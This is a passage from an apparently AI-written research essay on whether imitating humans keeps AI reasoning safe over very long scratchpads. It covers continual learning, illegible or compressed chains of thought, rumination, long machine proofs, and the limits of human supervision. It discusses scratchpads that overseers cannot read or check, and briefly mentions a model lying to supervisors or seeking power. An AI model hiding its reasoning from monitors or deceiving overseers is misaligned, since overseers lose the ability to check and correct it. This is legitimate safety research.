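They also suggest limiting how improbable the requests are. A developer can try increasingly improbable requests and stop when the answers stop improving, since going further adds risk without benefit. The same test would work for length. If an imitator's answers are no better at 300,000 tokens than at 100,000, the developer has no reason to let it write the other 200,000.

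## Whether an imitator can copy a person who learns along the way

Someone five months into a problem understands things that baffled them in the first week, and that understanding is in their head as well as their notes. But an imitator's weights (the parameters set by training) stay fixed while it writes, so the only difference between the imitator at token 1,000 and at token 900,000 is the text in its context.

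*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares current models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories and can follow a complicated conversation but can't form lasting new memories. Models learn quickly from their context and can pick up a new notation or writing style from a few examples, but this learning doesn't change their weights. An imitator with a long scratchpad is like an amnesiac with a thorough diary, and Premise 3 requires it to keep pace with a person who can form lasting memories.

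### Byrnes's objection

Cole Wyeth developed *Alignment Proposal* (2025) with fellow AI safety researcher Abram Demski. In their scheme, a person takes advice from a slightly smarter AI, under rules meant to make the advice safe to use. A developer then trains an imitator on what the person and the AI do together, and the imitator replaces the person and takes advice from a smarter AI. The scheme relies on Cohen and Hutter's claim that imitation is probably safe.

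Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, objected in the comments. He expanded on the objection in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). His argument runs roughly like this:

- A person who works on something for months gains new understanding, which changes their brain.
- A pure imitator has fixed weights, so it can change only through its scratchpad.
- Notes in a scratchpad can't replace changes to the weights.
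- So the imitator falls behind the person once the work depends on ideas that weren't in its training data.
- A developer could add a mechanism that updates the weights during the work, but the safety claim for pure imitation doesn't cover what that mechanism does.

Byrnes illustrates the last point with Pac-Man. Suppose an agent learns the game by copying people who are always nice to the ghosts, and then keeps improving through reinforcement learning on its score. He expects it to stop being nice very quickly, because being nice lowers its score.

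If he is right, a developer has to choose between an imitator that stops resembling the person and a system that is no longer a pure imitator. Premise 3 fails for the imitator, though perhaps fairly harmlessly, since a system that can't build on its own ideas won't get far with a dangerous plan. The system that learns is more capable, but the learning mechanism may change its aims.

Wyeth argued that people learn, so a good enough imitation of a person should learn too. Byrnes answered that the same reasoning would apply to AlphaZero.

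### Copying AlphaZero's improvement

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. At each move it searches ahead, running a neural network thousands of times. It then uses the results of finished games to adjust the network's weights, and repeats this process over millions of games.

It is easy to train an imitator to play like AlphaZero at one stage of its development. Byrnes asked whether an imitator could copy the improvement itself. Stop AlphaZero's training when its chess rating reaches 2500, about grandmaster level. Train a transformer on records of its whole development up to that point, freeze the transformer's weights, and have it continue the process. Would it reach 3500? (Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 3500 would score about 99.7% against one rated 2500.)

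Byrnes feels strongly that an imitator could not copy the way AlphaZero improves at chess as it trains. He puts this in the same category as copying a person who goes from a confused understanding of a new subject to expertise over months or years. Wyeth at first agreed that the claim that an imitator could do this was "certainly false", but he had been thinking of current systems. He expects a future imitation learner to be able to do it if it has the same chess simulator and plays about as many games as AlphaZero would.

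Gwern Branwen suggested how a language model might do something similar for Go in writing. It could list 14 promising moves and 14 replies to each, which makes nearly 200 positions and fits in a context of 200,000 tokens. It would then revise its estimate of each position and train on the revised estimates. Byrnes had no particular objection, because his point was that something has to update the weights, and training on the revised estimates does that.

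Byrnes's 2026 post explains why he thinks a network with frozen weights can't imitate a learner. He accepts that an ideal learner, one that considers every possible program, would eventually find the program that is doing the learning. But a transformer can represent only what its fixed stack of layers can compute, so training finds the closest match among those functions. The frozen network must then use its activations, the temporary values it computes while reading, to reproduce what another system did by changing its weights millions of times. He thinks the only practical way to find out what millions of learning steps produce is to run them, which means running the learning algorithm rather than imitating it.

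Researchers working on algorithm distillation claim to have trained transformers to imitate learning. Byrnes is unconvinced. He gives the example of watching a friend take an hour and 20 tries to beat a video game boss, then beating it yourself on your second try. You have learned how to beat that boss, but you haven't learned how to learn. A fair test would end the training records well before the teacher stops improving, then check whether the student discovers strategies the teacher had not yet found. One commenter offered a paper as a counterexample, but later conceded that they had misread its graph.

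Another commenter ran a small experiment that is closer to the right test, using a multi-armed bandit task, in which a player tries several slot machines to learn which pays best. The commenter trained an older type of network to imitate 50 steps of a standard learning rule, and found that the network kept learning up to step 100. So an imitator can copy a learner past the length of its demonstrations, at least when the learner has little to remember. That rule needs only a count and an average for each machine, whereas AlphaZero's network has 30 million weights by Byrnes's figure. Nobody in the discussion could say how far the result would generalize.

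### Imitating the way a person learns

Wyeth wants a developer to train an imitator "solely through imitation learning", so that it learns as it works because the people it copies do, rather than add a separate learning mechanism to a finished imitator. In the discussion of his proposal, he says the imitator would update its weights while it writes, or keep equally rich temporary values. Training would adjust how these updates work until the imitator's later output matched the person's. He doubts that ordinary context tokens would be enough, though a vast number of reasoning tokens might be in principle.

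This answers the Pac-Man example well. A game score has nothing to do with how people treat the ghosts, but Wyeth's training would compare the result of every update with what a real person went on to write. If learning made the imitator crueller than the person, its predictions would get worse and training would correct it.

The correction works only within the length of the records, though. Suppose the updates make the imitator 1% more confident in its own conclusions each day, and nothing similar happens to the person. This would hardly show in a three-day record, but over 150 days it would compound to more than a fourfold increase. Copying how people learn therefore runs into the same problem as copying what they write, because short records reveal least about a person's slowest changes.

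Wyeth also needs a good learning algorithm to start from, and he considers finding one an open technical problem. Imitation would then have to find the version of that algorithm that matches a particular person. Byrnes points out that even ambitious published searches for learning algorithms have covered only about 100 bits' worth of possibilities, far less than the information in one algorithm's source code. Wyeth sees no principled obstacle, and would weakly bet that something as simple as occasionally training a model on its own reasoning will be enough.

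Engineers already have ways to store information from text in a model's weights. NVIDIA describes one called TTT-E2E, in which a model keeps training to predict the text it is reading. In tests, the predictions of three-billion-parameter models kept improving as the context got longer, and the researchers found no limit to the trend.

But a scratchpad is the model's own text. If q(x) is the probability that the model gives to token x, and it draws the token from those same probabilities, the average direction of the update is

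Σ q(x) ∇log q(x) = ∇ Σ q(x) = ∇1 = 0.

The model will retain what it happened to write, but the prediction objective does not generally favour its good ideas over its bad ones, so something else has to select the text it learns from. Byrnes has argued elsewhere that errors will accumulate if the system keeps whatever it judges correct. If it keeps whatever gets results, the pursuit of results will gradually replace what it learned from people.

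One reply is that people also learn from experience without a score, and interpret what happens to them in light of the values they already have. An imitator could perhaps copy a person's judgement about which ideas are worth keeping. The whole process would then still be imitation, but only while the copied judgement stays reliable. We can't confirm from the records that it does past L.

### A thousand years, or many short lives

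Byrnes then asked why Wyeth needed advisers at all. If imitation can produce a faithful copy of an ordinary adult, Joe, that learns as he does, a developer could run a million copies at 100 times normal speed and have them work on AI safety.

Wyeth replied that it may be hard to imitate a human faithfully for 1,000 years. That would be a large distribution shift, and it isn't clear what correct imitation would be, since no human has lived that long. At 100 times normal speed, each copy would reach 1,000 subjective years in ten calendar years.

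Running many copies for a shorter time avoids this problem. A million copies working for one month each would produce over 83,000 years of labour. Wyeth thinks this would be powerful but much less capable than other ways of building AI. One drawback is that no copy could have an idea that takes more than a month of learning to reach, unless notes from earlier copies could reduce the time needed.

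A commenter in another discussion with Byrnes suggested that short horizons and an external memory could be enough to copy a person who learns along the way. The commenter imagined clever adults who can write but can't remember anything for more than an hour. These adults might still manage to invent almost anything if they took notes obsessively and kept improving how they organised them.

Byrnes's answer was "obviously not". He imagined a series of adults from a century before linear algebra, each with one hour to read the notes and add to them. He thought none of them would make progress, because becoming comfortable with that many unfamiliar ideas takes much longer than an hour.

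He is probably right about an hour, but the answer depends on how long each worker has. If each worker has H hours and needs K of them to absorb the notes, only H − K remain for new work. Progress stops when the field grows so large that K reaches H. Human science is a relay of this kind, with careers of about 40 years, and it hasn't stopped, partly because good textbooks keep K down. A month per worker might be enough for much useful research.

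This assumes that each copy can learn normally within its month. For an imitator with fixed weights, Byrnes thinks the notes have to be understandable in far less than an hour.

### A scratchpad that invents its own subject

Byrnes often brings up an experiment that nobody had run when he described it. Researchers would train a language model on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, then put linear algebra textbooks in its context. They would test whether it could answer hard questions that the textbooks don't answer and develop the subject further.

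In a long scratchpad, the imitator would have to develop new concepts as well as learn to use them. Suppose that by token 200,000 it has defined a matrix, by 300,000 it has worked out how to multiply matrices, and by 400,000 it has defined an eigenvector, a direction that a matrix stretches without turning. A person who had done this work would be fluent in these terms by then, and the imitator has to use them correctly for the remaining 600,000 tokens.

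Byrnes predicts that the imitator would fail. Each time it produces a token, the same fixed weights have to interpret the new vocabulary again within a limited number of layers. It needs some layers to interpret matrices before later layers can interpret multiplication, and more again for eigenvectors. Once the chain of ideas is longer than the layers can handle, he thinks the imitator can't interpret the notes, including those it has just written. He expects it to fail even with careful records of human discovery, such as the notes of Arthur Cayley and Hermann Grassmann, who helped to invent linear algebra.

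One commenter replied that a scratchpad gets around the limit on layers, because the early layers can process a clear sentence that the late layers produced. The stored activations for that sentence would work much like updated weights. Byrnes answered that textbooks already contain clear sentences, and that a scratchpad only adds more text of the same kind. The commenter agreed that Byrnes would be right if no text could explain eigenvectors to such a model in one pass, but thought that a near-future model might learn to write explanations suited to its own early layers, try several, and identify which ones helped.

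*Prosaic Continual Learning* also predicts that notes will become more useful as models get better at finding information in long contexts and at using old notes only when they are relevant. Some models still bring up irrelevant notes. Kimi K2.5 repeatedly mentioned one about an apple, while Claude ignored it.

Notes may also need a lot of room. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that a million tokens hold only about half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots. If text and audio capture enough, 40 million tokens might hold several months of experience. But Byrnes expects the failure to depend on how many new ideas build on one another, so more room doesn't answer his objection. If he is right, an imitator could handle a million tokens of new facts about familiar things and still fail to follow a 50-page theory with ten layers of definitions.

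Wyeth's prediction is closer to Byrnes's than their argument suggests. Wyeth agrees that learning in context without weight updates probably won't be enough, so he too should expect an imitator with fixed weights to struggle. But he would expect an imitator to succeed if it had learned to update its weights the way a person's brain changes. He and Byrnes therefore disagree mainly about whether imitation can teach a system to update itself. The commenters disagree with Byrnes about whether notes can replace those updates.

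Another commenter said that the limit on layers applies to any transformer, however a developer trains it. If so, the successes of reward-trained models are also evidence about Byrnes's claim. There have been some striking ones since March 2026, when Byrnes said mathematicians seemed to agree that language models had not produced useful new conceptual frames. In November, for example, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who had said in March that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas.

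Alpöge chose the approach, but Claude supplied key steps that he admits he doesn't yet fully understand, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. So at least some of the difficult ideas were not his, though it is less clear whether they were new concepts. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that OpenAI's earlier proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, combined many things people had already toyed with. The new proof looked completely different to him at first glance.

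Byrnes accepts that models can combine familiar ideas in new ways, so a new combination would fit his account. A series of new concepts, each defined in terms of the previous one, would be strong evidence against it. Even then, reward training might have taught Claude to write notes it could learn from. Imitation alone might not teach this, because people write notes for readers whose brains change as they read.

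Models trained only on old text could test this more directly. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several, with cutoffs from 1875 to 1930. Those cutoffs are too late for a test using linear algebra, but a researcher could give one model a textbook on the theory of computation, which began in the 1930s, and ask it to go beyond the book. The largest has 13 billion parameters, so a failure might only mean that the model was too small, but a success would be harder for Byrnes to explain.

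## What the long reasoning of current models shows

Almost every long scratchpad that outsiders can study comes from a reward-trained model. If one stops resembling human writing after 20,000 tokens, the cause may be the length or the reward training. Only an effect of length would count against premise 3, because nobody expects a reward-trained model to match people.

To separate the effects of length and reward training, a researcher could make two copies of a model trained only to predict human text, and put one of them through reward training. Both copies would then write about the same problems at the same lengths. If the writing of both got stranger as it grew longer, length would be the likely cause. If only the reward-trained copy's writing did, the likely cause would be the training, either alone or combined with length.

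Nobody seems to have published this comparison for long scratchpads. The tests of entropy drift included both pure predictors and instruction-tuned models, but they stopped at around a thousand tokens. Only partial comparisons exist for longer texts, such as one model run on two hosts, or a reward-trained model and the student models trained to imitate its text.

### Whether long scratchpads become unreadable

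Text that no person could read would be the clearest departure from human writing. The AI safety researcher Jozdien reported a lot of it in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025). He removed the multiple-choice options from the first 100 questions of GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and collected three DeepSeek-R1 scratchpads for each. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored how hard each scratchpad was to read, with higher scores for harder text. The average was 4.30, and 29.4% scored above 7. One scratchpad contained the phrase "girl monosand followers" in the middle of some chemistry.

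Jozdien accessed R1 through a service that forwards requests to companies hosting open models, and all his R1 requests went to a host called Targon. The blogger nostalgebraist (2026), in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, suspected that Targon had set the model up badly, and reran Jozdien's code through another host, Novita. The average score fell to 2.28, and no scratchpad scored above 5. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, both hosts stored the model's numbers at the same reduced precision, so precision doesn't explain the difference.

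R1 also made fewer errors through Novita. On the questions where its text through Targon had averaged 7 or more for illegibility, R1 was wrong 78% of the time through Targon and 48% through Novita. If the gibberish had been an efficient private language, R1 should have done worse without it.

Jozdien found this "pretty convincing" and accepted that the paper doesn't support some of its claims. He had also heard that the grader gave bad scores to some text that was readable but hard to follow. He still thinks a model might get some use out of illegible text, even if readable reasoning would help it more. The paper has some evidence for this from another model, QwQ-32B, which became less accurate when Jozdien cut off its scratchpads where they turned illegible. But that experiment only compares illegible reasoning with no further reasoning.

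*What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) describes another rerun of the original code, which also produced no gibberish from R1. The worst scratchpad, which scored 5, works through a series of organic reactions in ordinary English, doubling back every few lines with a "But careful" or a "But wait". GPT-4o gave the same texts consistent scores when asked again, so the grader hadn't changed. But other grader models gave different scores, and GPT-4o marked scratchpads down for switching language coherently or for being confused, even though confused reasoning is legible and common in people.

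So R1's gibberish most likely came from how one company ran the model. In nostalgebraist's experience, R1's scratchpads on these questions are long but fluent throughout. Therefore, neither reward training nor a length of several thousand tokens is enough to make a scratchpad unreadable.

Apollo Research and METR, which test AI systems for dangerous behaviour, have both seen OpenAI's models produce stretches of reasoning like the "parted disclaim marinade" in Carlsmith's example, then give readable answers. According to nostalgebraist, a typical scratchpad by OpenAI's o3 on a GPQA question starts out odd but readable and soon stops making sense. Length alone probably doesn't explain this, since R1 wrote at length about the same questions without any such change.

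The kind of training probably matters more. In a few published samples from o3 before its safety training, the repeated phrases are much rarer, although some ordinary words have already taken on unusual meanings. Safety training, rather than length or the reward for correct answers, thus seems to have caused the worst of the repetition. Outsiders can't check this because OpenAI doesn't give the public access to its models' raw scratchpads.

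### Private shorthand

Some strange text may be shorthand. DeepSeek-V3.2, a later model, begins its scratchpads on logic puzzles in nearly complete sentences, then starts to drop verbs, omit the spaces after commas and occasionally insert a Chinese word. DeepSeek gave long scratchpads less reward during training, so this could be the start of a compressed language that works better than English.

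But much of the shorthand saves no tokens. In puzzles about events named after animals, V3.2 shortens "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs", although each full word is one token and each abbreviation is two. Writing out every word in one passage reduced it from 92 tokens to 89. The occasional Chinese in models' scratchpads also contains typing errors, such as a character that makes no sense but sounds the same as one that does, which is an easy mistake for people who type Chinese by spelling out its sounds. Language models don't type, so they must have learned these errors from human text.

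V3.2 therefore seems to be imitating the rough notes of people in a hurry. That is mildly encouraging for premise 3, because the late part of the scratchpad still draws on human habits even after reward training. Imitation of rough notes doesn't explain o3's scratchpad, which contains phrases like "disclaim disclaim" that people don't write in their notes. A scratchpad could also become useless to a supervisor while remaining entirely human in style, because people's private notes can be unreadable to others.

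Another measure of readability is whether a less capable reader can use the text. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* tests this by giving weaker models part of a scratchpad and asking them to finish the task. Across 85,000 scratchpads from 12 reward-trained models, the scratchpads of the best-performing and the most efficient models helped least. This is weak evidence that the best models reason in an inhuman way, because a professor's working notes might also do little for a first-year student.

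### Going over the same ground

R1 differs from human reasoning more clearly in how often it repeats itself. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues divided 400 of R1's scratchpads into stages for *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, using GPT-4o to label the stages and checking its work. R1 restates the problem, breaks it into parts and reaches a first answer, then reconsiders that answer, often many times. In some of these rounds it tries a new approach, but in many it rechecks something it has already checked, which the researchers call rumination.

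In one example, R1 has to count the ways to seat eight people at a round table if three of them insist on sitting together. It soon gets 720, which is correct, but a second approach gives 240. R1 is still switching between the two answers in its thirteenth round of reconsideration, and in the twentieth it gets 480.

People also double-check, but they usually keep track of how sure they are and stop when they are sure enough. R1 writes that it is confident and then reopens the question. Marjanović and colleagues conclude that its statements of confidence don't reflect real monitoring of its progress. It is also poor at keeping to a length limit in its instructions. An imitator needs a human sense of when to stop if it is to give up when a person would.

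The researchers also tested whether longer reasoning was less accurate. They collected 50 scratchpads, each limited to 32,000 tokens, for each of 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics contest. For many of the problems, accuracy rose with length up to a point and then fell, and correct scratchpads were much shorter on average than incorrect ones. R1 showed the same pattern when it multiplied numbers of seven to eleven digits. It always succeeded with numbers of up to six digits and almost always failed with more than twelve.

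This doesn't prove that length causes mistakes. R1 determined the length of each attempt, and an attempt that has gone wrong tends to run longer because it hasn't reached an answer. Marjanović and colleagues suggest this explanation, along with another in which R1 reaches the right answer and then rejects it. Extra reasoning would be harmful only under the second explanation.

The researchers controlled the length of R1's scratchpads on a set of primary-school problems by cutting them off and asking for an answer. Without a cutoff, R1 wrote 1,388 tokens on average. Removing nearly half of that text reduced accuracy only slightly, so much of what R1 writes on easy problems isn't needed to solve them.

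Reward training could easily produce this habit. If a model gets the same reward for a correct answer however often it checks, training does little to discourage repeated checks. DeepSeek also filtered the examples that R1 later learned from, and people corrected some of them, so even R1's human-sounding hesitations may come partly from editing. But a pure imitator can get stuck too, as Mixtral did when a few silent turns made further silence likely. Nobody has measured how often an imitator would ruminate in a 32,000-token scratchpad.

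R1's memory for its own text was imperfect as well. The researchers asked it to pick a historical fact, solve ten contest problems and then repeat the fact. In 30% of the 50 trials, it did not state a fact at the start. In the rest, it recalled the fact almost 85% of the time. Some of the failures ended in gibberish.

The longest text in the study was 120,000 tokens of assorted documents with one odd fact hidden among them. R1 found the fact in 95 of 100 trials, but its responses sometimes went completely off topic. Asked what affected a user's mood, it switched to explaining a programming technique in Chinese. Marjanović and colleagues also ran R1 through an outside host, Together, so after the trouble with Targon it is hard to know how much of this was due to the model. In this test too, R1 was reading other people's documents, not continuing its own reasoning.

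The 32,000-token limit is 16 times the length of a ten-minute think-aloud record, so these scratchpads could exceed L on its strictest definition. But a person could type 32,000 tokens in a day and a half, and the first run that MIRI accepted was about three times that length.

### The length of machine proofs

Barlark's *AI Writes Math Proofs Twenty Times Longer Than Humans Do* (2026), an AI-written summary, describes a December study of 192 main theorems that OpenAI's agents proved in Lean. The agents' proofs were roughly twenty times as long as human proofs of statements of similar length. The human proofs came from 51 projects and from Mathlib, Lean's main library, which holds over 156,000 theorems.

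The study's explanation is what it calls compression debt, which is high when an author writes an argument out in full instead of splitting off lemmas that others can reuse. The agents avoided high debt as much as people did when choosing which theorems to build on, but they didn't avoid it in their own writing.

Other comparisons find a smaller gap. In *Lean Census* (2026), the median proof is 22 to 49 tokens of code long in AI-written libraries and 10 to 17 in human ones. For *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), researchers had models prove the propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. The standard English text averages 314 words per proof, while GPT-6 averaged 375, Claude Opus 568 and Claude Fable 702. So the excess may grow with the size of the job, from about double for a proposition of Euclid's to twenty times for the main theorem of a research project. (These studies used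 different models and counted different things, so this is only a guess.)

*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) explains part of the gap. Aryal compiled 96 of OpenAI's projects and compared them with Mathlib. The AI-written proofs were longer mostly because they used more automation, meaning commands that search for a small step and fill it in, often at length. But some differences remained among proofs without automation. A proof can be shortened by proving each repeated piece once and reusing it, and Mathlib's proofs had achieved 86% of the shortening possible this way, compared with 55% for OpenAI's.

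OpenAI's proofs also state many unnecessary intermediate claims. Removing these claims would make the proof smaller in 40% of cases, compared with 13% in Mathlib. *Lean Census* likewise counts 0.81 to 3.22 intermediate claims per theorem in AI-written libraries and 0.21 to 0.64 in human-written ones, although its counts include useful claims too.

The models can write more concisely when somebody wants them to. Levent Alpöge has acknowledged that the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis includes many unnecessary developments. Five days after he announced it, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis*, colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original.

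Incentives therefore look like a better explanation than limits on the models' abilities. Lean accepts a bloated proof as readily as an elegant one, while a human author also has to satisfy referees and library maintainers. A pure imitator trained on Mathlib would probably not write twenty times too much, unless an ordinary drift towards long-windedness added up over a large project. However, all of this evidence comes from finished proofs rather than scratchpads.

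### Effort that rises with difficulty

The best evidence that models' reasoning resembles people's comes from the length of their scratchpads. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, de Varda and colleagues (2025) compared the length of R1's scratchpads with the time people took over the same problems. Hu and Wang (2026) report in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* that the two measures had an average correlation of 0.57 within a type of task, and that their averages for different types had a correlation of 0.97.

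A correlation of 0.57 means that scratchpad length accounts for about a third of the variation in people's times. The correlation of 0.97 is less remarkable than it sounds, because it rests on just seven types of task. If some types are much harder than others, almost any sensible measure of effort will rank them roughly correctly.

Other researchers have found the same parallel in other tasks. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports it for dilemmas about which posts a website should remove, and *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports it for choosing between possible explanations. The second study adjusted for question length, because long questions take people longer to read. Question length alone had a correlation of 0.67 with people's response times, but the link between those times and the models' effort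 remained after the adjustment.

Critics doubt that this shows much about how the models reason. One group pointed out that models write at length even about 2 + 2, and suggested that the models had learned to be wordy. Another critic observed that a bird and a car can behave alike even though they work differently. De Varda and colleagues replied that they claim only that models and people distribute effort in similar ways, not that both go through the same steps. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine (2026) that a scratchpad improves a model's answers but needn't reflect what is happening inside it.

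Hu and Wang tested the wordiness explanation on two open OpenAI models. They compared easier and harder arithmetic, such as problems with two numbers versus three, or sums with and without a carry. The models wrote more for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. People were slower when a sum written in digits needed a carry, but not reliably slower when the sum was written in words. The larger model's scratchpads showed much the same pattern, which a general habit of wordiness would be unlikely to produce.

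They also varied the models' effort setting and found that it made no difference to the correlations. But it also made little difference to the length of the scratchpads, so the study can't show whether a scratchpad stays human-like when a model writes ten times as much about the same problem.

Hu and Wang mention another experiment that comes closer to separating the effects of reward from those of imitation. Yueqing Hu and colleagues trained student models to imitate the scratchpads of reward-trained models. The students' text still looked like extended reasoning, but the average correlation with human response times fell from 0.64 in the teachers to 0.34 in the students.

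This result counts against the safety argument that imitation preserves human-likeness and reward training erodes it. The reward-trained models distributed their effort more as people do, while the imitators copied the look of the reasoning but lost some of that pattern. However, these imitators were trained on the reasoning of other models, not people. Their size may also explain part of the drop, since developers use this kind of training mainly to make smaller, cheaper models. An imitator of human notes might do better, but it might have the same trouble because notes seldom record how long the writer spent on each line.

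*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* also compares R1's reasoning with how people read. Some sentences mislead readers about their grammar, such as "The old man the boats", in which "man" is the verb. R1 wrote more about these sentences, which people also find hard. But it also wrote long, looping analyses of simple control sentences that a person would understand at once. So R1 can match people on which of two sentences is harder and still spend far too much effort on both.

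Volunteers answered all of these short tasks on the spot, so a match on them is very weak evidence about reasoning in the fifth month of a research project.

### The scratchpad behind the unit-distance proof

The scratchpad that led OpenAI's model to the unit-distance result would be much better evidence. It is several times longer than R1's limit in *Thoughtology*, but outsiders have seen only abridged or edited versions.

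An abridged scratchpad can show which ideas the model tried and roughly in what order, so a mathematician can judge whether they are the kind a colleague might have. It can't show how often the model repeated itself, how long it kept trying an approach that wasn't working, or whether its English stayed coherent, because an editor would cut those passages first. Even the full text would come from a reward-trained model, and there would be no human record of the same work to compare it with.

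A mathematical scratchpad is also unlikely to reveal much about a model's motives. A model trying to place points in a plane has few occasions to lie to its supervisors or to pass up a chance to gain power. It could reason exactly like a good mathematician for 200,000 tokens, and a reader might still learn nothing about what it would do on such an occasion.

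## Human supervision when nobody can read the whole scratchpad

Past L, a developer has no human text to train on. People could make up for this by watching the imitator work and correcting it, but only if they can follow what it has written.

A person reading 250 words a minute needs 50 hours to read a million tokens. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents averaged about 41 tokens a second, a speed at which a million tokens takes under seven hours to write. More than seven people would have to read without a break to keep up with one agent. Reading all 130 billion tokens that those agents wrote would take one person over 3,000 working years.

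Checking takes longer than reading. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, mathematicians have needed weeks to untangle the 166-page manuscript from the Navier–Stokes run. At 500 words a page, they could have read it in five and a half hours. If untangling it takes one person two full working weeks, which is a guess, then checking a million-token scratchpad at the same rate would take about four months, nearly as long as a person would need to write it. The manuscript was also a finished argument, without the abandoned attempts that fill a scratchpad.

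Fifty readers could each read an hour's worth of the scratchpad, but none would know whether a step in their part relies on a mistake in somebody else's. Ought, a research organisation that studied how to divide hard thinking into small pieces, had people judge single steps of an argument without seeing the rest. They could identify some false arguments by finding an implausible step. But they often disagreed about which steps were valid, and Ought considered the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps.

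### Asking people what they would do next

DAgger, which the theory of compounding errors recommends as a cure for exposure bias, collects human answers in the situations that the learner itself gets into. Ross and colleagues set it out as a loop:

1. Train an imitator on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the imitator act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each one.
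4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new imitator, and return to step 2.

After enough rounds, the developer keeps the imitator that does best in testing. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes asking the expert whether they agree with the learner's action and, if not, what the learner should have done instead.

A second advantage of DAgger is that it can provide some human data past L. An imitator can write 900,000 tokens overnight, and a person then only has to read them and write what comes next. The reading takes about 45 hours, whereas writing a record of that length would take months.

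But each of these answers takes a lot of work, because a person has to read the entire text so far to give it. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games, where answers were easier to get. In one, a person showed the learner how to steer a racing car, and a driver can tell from one picture which way to steer. In the other, a planning program played Super Mario Bros., and a program can answer as often as necessary. The formal guarantee also requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, and each round produces new scratchpads for somebody to read.

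The answers also come from newcomers, who may continue the text differently than its author would. If they skim it, the imitator learns what people write after skimming.

### Calling a person when the imitator is unsure

The imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* calls on a person only when it is unsure what that person would do. It keeps a large collection of models of the person and gives more weight to those that have predicted the person well. At each step it considers a model only if the model's weight is at least a fraction α of the total weight of all the models ranked at or above it.

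For each possible action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any leading model gives. Suppose one leading model gives "so" 60% and "but" 40%, and the other gives them 40% and 60%. The imitator writes each word with probability 40% and lets the person choose the remaining 20% of the time. As long as the correct model is among the leading ones, the imitator never picks an action on its own with a higher probability than the person would.

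This rule suits the problem past L, where models that make the same predictions about every short record begin to make different ones. Suppose the author gives up after five months, and the model that includes giving up takes 20 more bits to describe than one that doesn't. The correct model then starts with about a millionth of the other's weight, and short records can't change that ratio. If α is one in a hundred million, the imitator considers both models, finds in the fifth month that their predictions differ, and starts calling the person. If α is one in a thousand, it ignores the correct model and keeps working.

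The paper proves that the calls become rarer over time, though they may never stop. If the correct model starts with weight w, it stays among the leading models throughout with probability at least 1 − α/w. The most important result for safety is about events that would be unlikely if the person had acted the whole time. If such an event has probability p, and p is very small, then the probability that the imitator causes it while the correct model stays among the leaders is at most roughly

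t²s / (log(1/p))³, where s = |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³.

Here t is the number of steps and |A| is the number of possible actions. The limit goes to zero as p does. Pinsker's inequality gives no such guarantee for rare events.

However, the limit is extremely loose for a long scratchpad. With a million tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, an α of 0.01, and the generous assumption that the correct model starts with half of all the weight, the formula guarantees nothing unless p is below about one in 10^(60 million). Drawing tokens at random would produce any particular million-token text with a far higher probability, about one in 10^(4.7 million). So at this length the guarantee covers little except things the person would never do.

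The method may work much better than its worst case. In the paper's toy example, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, and an imitator has about half a million models of the agent. A client quits if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator called the agent about 487 times per run, or on 1.5% of steps, and no client quit.

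The paper's main assumption is that the collection contains the correct model, which it acknowledges is unrealistic in many settings. It also gives no general method for choosing α, which should be a few orders of magnitude smaller than w, and nobody knows w.

Two further assumptions cause trouble for scratchpads in particular. The first is that the person chooses each action in light of everything that has happened so far. If an imitator asked for help on 1.5% of a million tokens, it would ask about once every 67 tokens, so the person would have to read along from the beginning. The second, which the paper calls fairness, is that the person acts the same way regardless of who took the earlier actions. Real people don't, because someone who wrote the earlier text remembers thoughts that a newcomer never had.

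### Letting people decide how to extend the data

When several predictors fit the short records equally well, the network's inductive bias determines which one training produces. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, based on work with Paul Christiano, proposes using human judgement to choose instead.

The proposal's example is a set of labelled dog photos in which every husky is standing on snow. The developer wants to label new photos, some of which show huskies on grass. A network might learn that white pixels in the lower half of a photo mean "husky", since that fits the labelled photos perfectly. So the developer searches for the written instructions, z, with the highest value of

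log P(z) + Σ log P(label | photo, z).

The first term measures how plausible people find the instructions, and the second measures how accurately people who followed them would label the photos with known answers. The search has to try many instructions, so models that imitate people's judgements estimate both terms. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" beats the rule about white pixels because people find it more plausible. People then use the winning instructions to label some of the new photos, and a final model trains on their answers, so it never has to label a kind of photo that was missing from its training.

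For scratchpads, z would be a written account of how people reason over months. An account in which the author never gives up is simpler, but almost anyone would find it more plausible that the author gives up after some months. Human judgement therefore helps in the kind of case where favouring simplicity misleads an imitator.

The proposal is presented as closer to a research proposal than an algorithm. Its acknowledged difficulties include that the instructions could be too long to read and that searching through long texts for better ones is hard. Some knowledge may also be impossible to put into words. For example, people recognise dogs by features they couldn't describe. One suggested remedy is to replace some of the text with a neural network whose parts have written labels, such as "this neuron detects dog ears".

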